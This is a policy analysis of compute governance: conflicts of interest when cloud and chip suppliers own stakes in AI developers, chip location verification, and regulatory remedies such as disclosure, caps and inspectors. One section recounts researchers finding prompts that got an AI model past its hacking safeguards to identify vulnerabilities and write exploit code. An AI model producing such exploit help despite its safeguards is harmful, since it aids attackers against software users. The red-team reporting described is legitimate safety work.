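A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a response but can't speed it up. They could disconnect the chip, but inspectors would notice the missing responses and could ask to see the chip. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine, so it depends on how well the chip protects the key.

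A regulator would want to know more than a chip's location. A chip in Singapore will correctly report where it is even if a Chinese developer is renting it. To reveal such use, the chip or its software would have to keep a signed record of how much work it did and for whom.

Nvidia's stakes in developers matter little for location checks, because officials could run the servers themselves and test the reported distances by buying some chips and moving them around. The stakes matter more for records of how chips are used, because Nvidia would write the software that monitors developers it part-owns. It could leave gaps that outsiders would struggle to find, or learn things about one developer that would help another. Its current tracking requirement also covers only specialist clouds outside the United States, so it wouldn't apply to OpenAI's planned data centres in Ohio.

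### What it would cost to cut off a developer

A supplier that cuts off a developer loses the profit margin on its sales, M, but can earn some of it back, R, by selling the capacity to someone else. If it owns a share s of the developer, it also loses that share of any fall in the developer's value, D:

cost = M − R + s × D

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, so a six-month suspension would cost Amazon about $5.5 billion in revenue. Its lost profit would be smaller, because it would also save some costs. Lichtenberg estimates that Amazon's shares in Anthropic are worth about $161 billion at the flotation price. If the suspension reduced Anthropic's value by an illustrative 20%, those shares would lose about $32 billion in value.

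The total would therefore be between $32 billion, if Amazon recovered its whole margin from other customers, and just under $38 billion, if it recovered nothing and had no costs to save. Some of the capacity would be hard to rent out quickly. Anthropic said in the April announcement of its agreement with Amazon that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Customers whose software runs only on Nvidia's GPUs would have to adapt it before they could use those chips. Amazon would also lose sales fees and annoy its own customers, more than 100,000 of whom ran Claude through its cloud.

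The table applies the same assumptions to other suppliers.

| Supplier and developer | Minimum revenue in six months | Loss on the stake if the developer's value falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic | $5.5 billion | $32 billion |
| Google, Anthropic | about $8 billion | $29 billion |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | unpublished | $6 billion |
| TSMC, Anthropic | indirect, unpublished | $0.1 billion |

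Amazon's loss would be about $58 billion if it had already converted all its notes into shares. TSMC's would be only $0.1 billion, but TSMC cannot easily cut off Anthropic alone, because the companies it makes chips for also supply many other customers. A cloud provider can suspend a single account, so the suppliers that can most precisely target one developer also have the most to lose as shareholders.

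The formula should include only the part of the fall in value that the supplier itself causes. If the government has already publicly banned a developer's main model, the developer's shares will fall whatever Amazon does, and Amazon saves little by resisting. The conflict of interest is greatest earlier, when only the supplier has noticed a problem. If reporting the problem had a 10% chance of leading to the suspension described above, the expected cost to Amazon would be up to $3.8 billion.

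A fine would have to be very large to outweigh this. If officials discovered half of all unreported problems, the fine for staying silent would have to exceed

3.8 ÷ 0.5 = $7.6 billion

Individuals who wilfully violate US export law can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and a rise in the share price can't compensate a manager for that. But this penalty applies only where there is a legal duty, and American cloud providers have no general duty to report a domestic developer's dangerous model.

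### Why a shareholder might act anyway

A shareholder also loses money if a developer causes a disaster. Suppose a supplier believes that a model may do something that would wipe out the developer's whole value, and that suspending the developer would prevent it. Suppose also that a suspension would certainly cut the value of the supplier's stake by 20%. Counting only its shares, the supplier's expected loss is smaller if it suspends the developer whenever the probability of disaster is above 20%.

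A larger stake doesn't change how likely a disaster must be before the supplier gains financially by suspending the developer, because it raises the cost of suspending and the cost of a disaster in the same proportion. A government would want to act at a much lower probability, because the harm to the public isn't limited to the value of the shares. A 1% chance of a disaster that killed thousands of people would be alarming, but it would cost the shareholder on average only 1% of its stake, even if the disaster made the shares worthless.

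A short interruption is easier to justify. If pausing a model for two weeks reduced the developer's value by only 1%, a shareholder would gain from the pause whenever the chance of disaster was above 1%. Suppliers also have reasons to act that don't depend on owning shares. A cloud company that sold a model involved in a disaster could face lawsuits and lose other customers.

Owning shares can also help a supplier to see problems, if the shares come with consultation rights or regular accounts. A supplier that provides money in stages can attach safety conditions to each payment. A contract could require an outside laboratory to test each new model before the next payment, just as Google can tie funding to Anthropic's revenue. No such safety condition is publicly known, though large parts of the contracts are secret. It would have the most effect on a developer that was short of money, which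 Anthropic is not.

### How the law treats banks and auditors

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and US rules don't allow an audit firm to own even one share in a company it audits. The firm has to sell its shares or give up the audit, because investors would otherwise have little reason to trust its opinion.

The law is more tolerant of conflicts of interest at banks. A bank must report suspicious transactions, normally within 30 days of detecting them, even if it earns money from the customer, has lent them large sums or has another financial interest in them. It must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for making one.

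US law limits how much a bank can lend to a company that its group part-owns, mainly to protect the bank from making bad loans. If a banking group's investment arm owns 15% or more of a company's equity, the law presumes that the group and the company are affiliated, whether or not the shares carry votes. The group's bank can then generally lend that company no more than 10% of the bank's capital. Under the same test, Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic would fall just below the 15% threshold.

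Reporting duties work for banks only because examiners can inspect their records and punish failures. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion for failing to monitor customers' transactions properly. Despite its duty to report, it had let much of this activity go unchecked for years.

The bank model suits duties of counting and recording, such as reporting how many chips a developer used, because a regulator can check the numbers against other evidence. Verifying a developer's safety tests is closer to an audit, since it requires judging whether the tests were good enough. A supplier with a stake in the developer is badly placed to make that judgement, and under the auditors' rules it would not be allowed to.

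### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found prompts that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

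Amazon told Anthropic about the problem first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else (Herrera and Nolan 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate step, in which Amazon called officials that evening to share a report. At least five other companies called too. A source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. It is unclear whether any of the others were Anthropic's suppliers.

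On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. That evening the Commerce Department ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the United States. Officials treated giving a foreign national access to a model as an export, even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

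Suppliers played little part in carrying out the order. Amazon's cloud business removed the models from its own service at Anthropic's request, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, and there is no sign that any supplier withdrew computing power. The episode therefore tests whether a supplier will report a developer it part-owns, but not whether it will cut one off.

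Amazon's warning seems to have triggered the order, but the government had other reasons for it. Nolan (2026) lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had also clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

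The warning is surprising if one considers only Amazon's financial interest as a shareholder in Anthropic. Anthropic had provided more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's charitable explanation is that Amazon's staff were genuinely alarmed. Amazon may also have wanted to help its own Nova models, but it had far more to lose as a shareholder than Nova could plausibly gain. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, which fits alarm better than an attempt to hurt one competitor.

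Jassy may also not have expected such a drastic response, since the US government had never explicitly restricted the release of a frontier model. If he thought the chance of a long suspension was 1%, the expected loss on Amazon's stake, at its November value, would have been only about $0.3 billion. A supplier that has seen what happened to Anthropic may be more reluctant to give a warning next time. Amazon itself stepped back from the talks between Anthropic and the government after its first warning.

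The reported weakness seems to have been minor. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough.

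Officials lacked a quick, independent way to assess the warning. Egan and Heim had recommended building the expertise to do this in the Commerce Department. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did test the old and new safeguards before the government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

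The withdrawal did no lasting damage to Anthropic's value, which was higher at its November flotation than in its May funding round. The 20% fall assumed above would therefore be more realistic for a long loss of computing power than for a 19-day withdrawal of two models.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so it is unclear whether a court would have upheld the order. A supplier told to cut off a developer on similar grounds might go to court instead, particularly if it had $32 billion to lose.

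Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate such weaknesses. Their draft bases the rating on how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The three cloud companies could gain from a low rating because they own shares in AI developers, but they also compete with developers and could gain from a high one. Outsiders can check the ratings for bias only if the group publishes the evidence behind them.

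### What suppliers said about slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed outside tests, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

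Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the September call, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Of the three, only Hassabis works for a supplier that owns part of Anthropic. But he leads a competing AI developer within Google, so his support is weak evidence of how Google's cloud business would treat a customer that refused to slow down.

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have no widely known position on the proposals. This is only weak evidence that they oppose them, since companies often avoid taking sides on rules that may never pass. But no supplier is known to have offered to limit the computing power it sells, so there is no known promise that a government could hold a supplier to.

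The cloud companies' contracts protect their revenue during a slowdown. Over 90 days, Anthropic would still owe Amazon at least $2.7 billion or so and Google about $4.1 billion, and it could use the capacity to serve customers. For these two suppliers, the main cost of a short pause would be a fall in the value of their shares in Anthropic. Chip makers have less protection because they depend on new orders, which a long slowdown would reduce.

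A slowdown covering all developers would also hurt Anthropic's shareholders less than one Anthropic adopted alone, since its rivals could not use the time to overtake it. Mowshowitz concluded from the October version of Anthropic's filing that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps only together with the industry. This was partly wrong, since Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No supplier is known to have objected publicly.

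Cloud companies could help enforce some of Amodei's proposals. If the government blocked a large training run, the provider could probably tell from technical data whether the developer had started it anyway. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be harder to check. The provider may be able to tell from a bill that a developer is running a finished model on 50,000 chips, but not whether the model is answering customers or helping researchers design its successor. Only someone inside the developer could find that out, which may be one reason Amodei also wants evaluators there.

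### Which duties a government can enforce

Keeping records of computing power is the duty a supplier is most likely to carry out despite a conflict of interest. A government can order the supplier to produce these records, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its study of AI partnerships. It can then compare the supplier's bills with the developer's payments, the number of chips in the data centre and the electricity they used. A supplier that wanted to hide a large training run would need the developer's help and would leave evidence in several places.

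Export licences are also enforceable, because officials can require paperwork for each shipment and inspect where the chips went. Some chips are still smuggled, but rarely because the supplier owns shares in the buyer. Location checks would help if Congress made them compulsory, but for now Nvidia can withdraw or weaken its own requirement at any time.

An order to suspend a named customer would also be enforceable if it had a sound legal basis. If the supplier shut off the chips running a large model, thousands of users would notice within minutes. A secret training run would be harder to detect from outside, but inspectors could visit the data centre. The supplier's stake would still give it a reason to delay, appeal or lobby against the order, and a few days' delay could matter in an emergency.

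Other duties depend on goodwill, because nobody can easily prove that a cloud company noticed something worrying and decided not to mention it. The law can require reports about defined events, such as a training run above a threshold, but it is hard to write a rule for every sign of danger. The weakness in Fable was not a defined event. Amazon found it by testing a model that was already on sale, which it could have done without being a shareholder or even a supplier.

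A regulator also cannot count on a supplier to refuse a developer that it considers reckless, or to attach safety conditions to its money. Such decisions can be valuable, and a large shareholder may sometimes have more influence than a regulator, but each supplier decides for itself how much risk is too much and may consider only its own financial losses.

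## Which rules would reduce the conflicts of interest, and at what cost?

American law lets a supplier own part of a customer unless the stake may substantially lessen competition. Proposed changes range from requiring suppliers to disclose their stakes publicly to requiring them to sell. The milder rules impose little burden, but they leave the supplier with the same financial interest in the developer.

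### Publishing stakes and linked contracts

A disclosure rule could require a supplier to list its shares, notes, warrants and guarantees in a developer alongside its sales contracts with that developer. Aguirre warns that close ties along the supply chain may make reporting rules harder to enforce, because so little about those ties is public.

As a partial model, the United States already requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares to report it publicly. This rule doesn't cover Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares because they carry no votes. Counting non-voting shares and convertible notes would fix this, but a 5% threshold would still exclude Nvidia, AMD and TSMC. A threshold of $100 million would cover all seven suppliers that bought shares alongside Anthropic's flotation.

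The paperwork for disclosure would be cheap for companies of this size. The loss of secrecy is a bigger problem. If cloud companies could see each other's prices, they might stop undercutting one another, and delivery dates could reveal when a developer plans to train its next model. A workable rule would require companies to publish totals and give the details only to regulators. Amazon would still lose as much if Anthropic's value fell, but officials would know this when they weighed Amazon's advice.

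### Filing minority deals in advance

Congress could require merger filings for purchases of non-voting shares and convertible notes, which are now largely exempt. Officials would then see any additional rights the investor was getting before the deal closed. In the UK, the competition authority learned of Google's rights in Anthropic 18 months after Google obtained them.

The main cost is delay, usually 30 days. If a developer had to borrow $10 billion for that time at 9% a year, the rate on Broadcom's notes, it would pay

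$10 billion × 0.09 × 30 ÷ 365 = $74 million

or 0.7% of the investment. A developer about to run out of cash could suffer more.

Companies may also redesign their deals to avoid new rules. A filing rule that covered only shares would give suppliers a reason to use licences, loans and guarantees instead. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that its $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with Groq "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) asked the Justice Department and the FTC to review such deals as they would mergers. The FTC's chair had announced an inquiry into these deals on 16 January.

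### The Google search case

The Justice Department has tried once to make a supplier sell its stakes in AI developers. In August 2024, a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, mainly by paying browser and phone companies to make it the default search engine. That November, the department and a group of states proposed remedies that included a ban on Google owning any interest in a competing AI product that answers users' questions. The ban would have forced Google to sell its Anthropic shares.

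According to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025), Anthropic objected in February 2025 that a forced sale would lower its market value and weaken its ability to develop new products. It argued that its much larger rivals would then gain market power, the opposite of what the government wanted.

The department dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that new evidence pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for 30 days' notice of future investments, including those too small to require an ordinary merger filing.

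Judge Amit Mehta refused to require even the notice. In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he reasoned that a remedy must fit the violation, and Google had not broken the law through an acquisition or joint venture. He also refused to stop Google from favouring its own products, partly because its AI competitors do the same. Meta, for example, distributes its models through WhatsApp. *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, points out that it was not enough for the government to show that a practice "could" harm competition later.

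Both sides appealed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in October, contests only the judge's refusal to ban Google's payments for default placement. The department is therefore no longer seeking either the sale or the notice in this case.

The judge did not decide whether Google's stake in Anthropic was harmful, because the case was about search. To force a sale, the government would have to sue over the stake itself or pass a new law. Google bought another $10 billion of Anthropic shares in November 2026. The notice rule would have covered that purchase and given officials a month to challenge it.

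### Barriers inside the supplier

A cloud company that supplies an AI developer can learn the developer's secrets and use them to compete with it. An information barrier would forbid the staff who handle the developer's computing to share what they learn with the cloud company's own AI researchers or investment managers.

Broadcom accepted such a barrier in 2017, when it bought Brocade, a maker of switches for data-storage networks. Broadcom sold chips to Cisco, Brocade's main competitor, so it knew about Cisco's plans. The FTC allowed the purchase on condition that the staff working on Cisco's chips had separate facilities and a separate computer system.

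For AI, the main drawback of an information barrier would be slower joint engineering. A developer that helps a cloud company improve its accelerators has to share details of its models with the chip designers, some of whom may also work with the cloud company's own AI researchers. A barrier also has little effect on the cloud company's chief executive, who remains responsible for both the cloud business and the investment in the developer.

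The rule would need a safety exception so that an engineer who noticed an unusual training run could still report it to the government. Otherwise, a rule that protects a developer from its competitors would also keep regulators from learning about such runs.

### Equal terms during a shortage

*AI Neutrality* (2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, proposes that AI model providers treat similar customers alike in price, speed and quality. Providers would need a good reason to favour their own uses, or uses in which they have a "material interest". The proposal concerns companies that sell access to models, but a similar rule could apply to suppliers of computing power. Under such a rule, Nvidia could not deliver chips to OpenAI sooner than to a similar developer just because it owns part of OpenAI.

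Vipra and Myers West point out in *Computational Power and AI* that governments have used non-discrimination rules against monopolies over critical infrastructure before. Railways, for instance, had to carry different customers' goods on equal terms.

Equal treatment is harder to define when there are too few chips. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 accelerators, and developers A, B and C order 60,000, 60,000 and 30,000. If the supplier divides the chips in proportion to the orders, each developer gets two thirds of what it wants. But B could double its order to 120,000, even though it needs only 60,000. It would then receive

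100,000 × 120,000 ÷ 210,000 = 57,143

while A's delivery would fall from 40,000 to about 28,600 and C's from 20,000 to about 14,300. Non-refundable deposits would discourage inflated orders, but they would favour the developers with the most cash.

The rule would also have to be precise. In the Google case, Mehta rejected a ban on retaliation "in any form" because it did not specify what Google had to avoid. A rule for chips would need to define which customers count as similar and how long a delay can last before it needs an explanation.

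A duty to supply everyone also makes it harder for a supplier to turn away a developer it considers reckless. The law could allow refusals on safety grounds, but a supplier might use that exception against a rival of a developer it partly owns. One compromise would let the supplier suspend service immediately and require a regulator to confirm or reverse the decision within days.

### How du Pont lost its General Motors shares

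American courts have considered whether rules of conduct can replace the sale of a supplier's stake. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against du Pont's 23% stake in its customer General Motors, noting that du Pont had supplied about two thirds of the carmaker's paint and other finishes in 1946 and 1947. The Court left the remedy to a lower court.

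That lower court let du Pont keep the shares, but gave most of the votes to du Pont's own shareholders and barred du Pont and General Motors from giving each other preferential terms or sharing directors. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this plan and gave du Pont up to ten years to dispose of the whole stake. The majority thought du Pont's shareholders would still want General Motors to favour du Pont, and that General Motors' managers would know this. It also thought that no list of prohibitions could cover every form of improper influence, and that proving each breach could take years. It considered a sale "simple, relatively easy to administer, and sure".

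Du Pont had also offered to give up the votes entirely. The court objected that du Pont could still pressure General Motors by threatening to sell the shares to someone who would regain the votes. Anthropic's non-voting shares also generally gain a vote when Amazon or Google sells them, but the threat would be weaker because Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote.

The remedy was slow and expensive. Time's *Du Pont's Billion-Dollar Problem* reports that the legal fight lasted twelve years and puts the stake at 63 million shares, worth about $2.8 billion. Du Pont was to distribute many of the shares to its shareholders, who faced heavy taxes on them. The Senate Finance Committee backed a bill that changed the tax treatment for this case alone.

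The court ordered the sale only after the government had proved a violation. It then held that hardship did not justify a weaker remedy that did not work. Nobody has proved that Amazon or Google broke the law by owning part of Anthropic, so a government that wanted a similar result without a long trial would need a new law.

### Caps and separation

Several groups want such a law. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests, among other options, barring chip designers from investing in AI developers or keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) puts structural separation first in its plan for federal legislation. Its later *After the AI Crash* (2026) calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment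 banking. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require some companies to separate their AI business from the rest.

A law on AI suppliers would have to name minority shares, convertible notes and guarantees, because courts could read general wording narrowly. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods that they produced or had an interest in, to protect independent coal mines and other producers. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a separate company whose shares it owned.

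A cap would leave suppliers with small stakes. At the flotation price, Anthropic's issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. If a supplier owned 5% and a suspension cut Anthropic's value by 20%, the supplier would lose

5% × 20% × $1,100 billion = $11 billion

That loss is a third of what Amazon would lose on its present shares, but still twice the $5.5 billion that Anthropic must pay Amazon every six months on average. A cap of about 2.5% would make the two amounts equal.

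Even a 5% cap would force very large sales. Amazon would have to sell about $106 billion of Anthropic shares and Google about $92 billion, not counting the shares still due from Amazon's notes. The total is 2.4 times what the public bought in Anthropic's flotation. If the two companies had ten years, as du Pont did, they would have to sell about $20 billion a year between them at that price. Buyers who knew about the deadline would probably demand a discount.

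A cap on outside stakes would also not address Google's larger conflict of interest, because Google owns all of Gemini. Separating cloud companies from AI models would remove that conflict, but with greater drawbacks. Google designs its chips, data centres and models together, and a split could make each less efficient. *Evaluating Proposed Remedies in Google Search Case* (2025), from CCIA, an industry association whose members include Google and Amazon, argues that forced break-ups have been rare and that many did not restore competition. The report concerns Chrome and Android, but the risk of a failed break-up is at least as great for products that depend on each other's engineering.

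### Checks by an independent body

An independent body could verify how much computing power developers use, and suppliers would not have to sell their shares in those developers. Its inspectors would own no shares in suppliers or developers, and would have the right to check cloud bills and enter data centres.

The Google case provides a small precedent. Although Mehta rejected the notice duty, he approved a Technical Committee to help the government enforce the other remedies. The federal government, the states and Google each choose one member, and these three choose two more. Members must have expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics, privacy and data security. They advise on standards and audit how competitors use Google's search services, but the government and the court keep the power to enforce the judgment.

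A similar committee for computing power would need more staff. If it employed 200 inspectors and engineers at $500,000 each a year, including equipment and travel, it would cost $100 million a year, about 0.3% of what Anthropic alone was spending on computing and infrastructure in late 2026. The security risk would be a greater drawback than the expense, because the committee would hold secrets from every major developer and would attract spies.

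Independent inspectors would remove the supplier's conflict of interest only from the tasks they took over. They could count chips and confirm a suspension, but an engineer at the cloud supplier might still be the first to notice something strange. Aguirre suggests that unbundling, which regulators have used to separate business activities in electricity and rail, might also make third-party reporting easier in AI.

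### Who would replace the suppliers' money?

Developers need enormous amounts of capital. The Vanderbilt report on an AI crash cites J.P. Morgan analysts who forecast $5 trillion in AI infrastructure investment. Suppliers have the cash, understand the technology and profit from the resulting orders, so they may invest when others will not.

This objection has become weaker for Anthropic since the company made it in 2025. Cloud companies provided $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026, and the public bought more than three times as much in the flotation as the suppliers did. The objection is stronger for OpenAI, which Amazon and Nvidia promised up to $80 billion in February 2026. Smaller developers may have even fewer alternatives to supplier money. A law could allow them more of it until they reached a certain size, but the supplier would then gain influence when the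 developer was most dependent.

Suppliers could also replace shares with loans. Broadcom owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares after the flotation but had agreed to accept up to $42 billion of its notes. A limit on shares alone would leave most of that exposure in place, while a limit on all financing would cut off money that some data centres need.

Another objection is that forced sales would spread a developer's shares among many small owners. A shareholder with 0.001% of a company gains little from studying its safety tests, while a supplier with 14% has a strong financial reason to find out about a possible disaster. At Anthropic the loss of oversight would be modest, because Amazon and Google cannot vote and the founders would keep control. The loss would be greater at a developer whose supplier had a board seat or a veto. Pension funds and other large investors could take over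 some of the oversight, though they would know less about the technology.

Rules in one country may also move deals elsewhere. An American cap could bind Amazon and Google worldwide, but foreign suppliers could still invest in developers outside the United States. If Amazon had to sell Anthropic shares, a foreign state's investment fund could buy them, which would remove the supplier's conflict but create a different security problem. The Groq deal suggests that companies may respond to merger rules by changing a deal's legal form, which is easier than moving the deal abroad.

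### More suppliers or fewer?

Competition policy generally seeks more suppliers, so that developers can refuse bad terms and buyers pay less. This can conflict with compute governance, which relies on a government being able to reach most of the world's AI computing power through a handful of companies.

Suppose every supplier has a 95% chance of reporting an illegal training run on its own machines. With three suppliers, the chance that all of them would report such a run is 0.95³, or 86%. With twenty, it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A developer trying to avoid scrutiny would need to find only one unreliable supplier with enough chips. But if one of three suppliers proved unreliable, it might control a third of all capacity.

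The two aims also conflict over the speed of development. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that competition can push developers to neglect safety, while fear of antitrust law discourages them from testing models together or agreeing to pause. He proposes clearer guidance and legal protection for such cooperation. Aguirre adds that industry concentration might make common standards easier to set, but could also help companies collude and would concentrate power.

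The table shows how each remedy affects the two aims.

| Remedy | Competition | Compute governance |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | helps, if prices stay confidential | helps officials judge a supplier's advice |
| Filings for minority deals | helps officials find harmful terms early | helps them find side rights early |
| Information barriers | protect developers' secrets | hurt if they block safety reports |
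| Equal terms | protect smaller developers | hurt if suppliers cannot refuse a reckless customer |
| Caps on stakes | weaken favouritism but reduce funding | lower the cost of reporting or suspending a developer |
| Separating cloud from models | removes favouritism towards in-house models | makes in-house computing visible as sales to a customer |
| Independent inspectors | little effect if they protect secrets | replace the supplier's word with outside evidence |
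| More suppliers | gives developers more choice | creates more companies to inspect |

Disclosure and filings serve both aims at modest cost, while independent inspectors mainly help compute governance. Caps and separation can also serve both aims, but their main drawback is that they reduce funding and joint engineering. Equal terms and information barriers need exceptions for safety, and a regulator would have to prevent suppliers from abusing the exceptions.

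Adding suppliers gives buyers more choice but makes compute harder to govern, and the size of this trade-off depends on the stage of the supply chain. A new cloud company that buys Nvidia's GPUs gives developers another option, while Nvidia and TSMC can still count the chips. A new chip factory gives accelerator designers an alternative to TSMC but probably still needs ASML's machines. A second maker of EUV machines would weaken the strongest chokepoint, particularly if its government did not cooperate on export controls.

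The European Commission's 2026 proposals would mostly add suppliers at the stages where doing so would weaken governance less. According to DigiconAsia, they would triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and seek €120 billion of investment in chips by 2035. Europe would make at least 20% of the world's most advanced chips by 2030. If the plan worked, developers would depend less on TSMC and the American cloud companies, so a rule enforced through those companies would cover less of the world's computing power. European regulators would have to inspect the new suppliers themselves and share the results with other governments.
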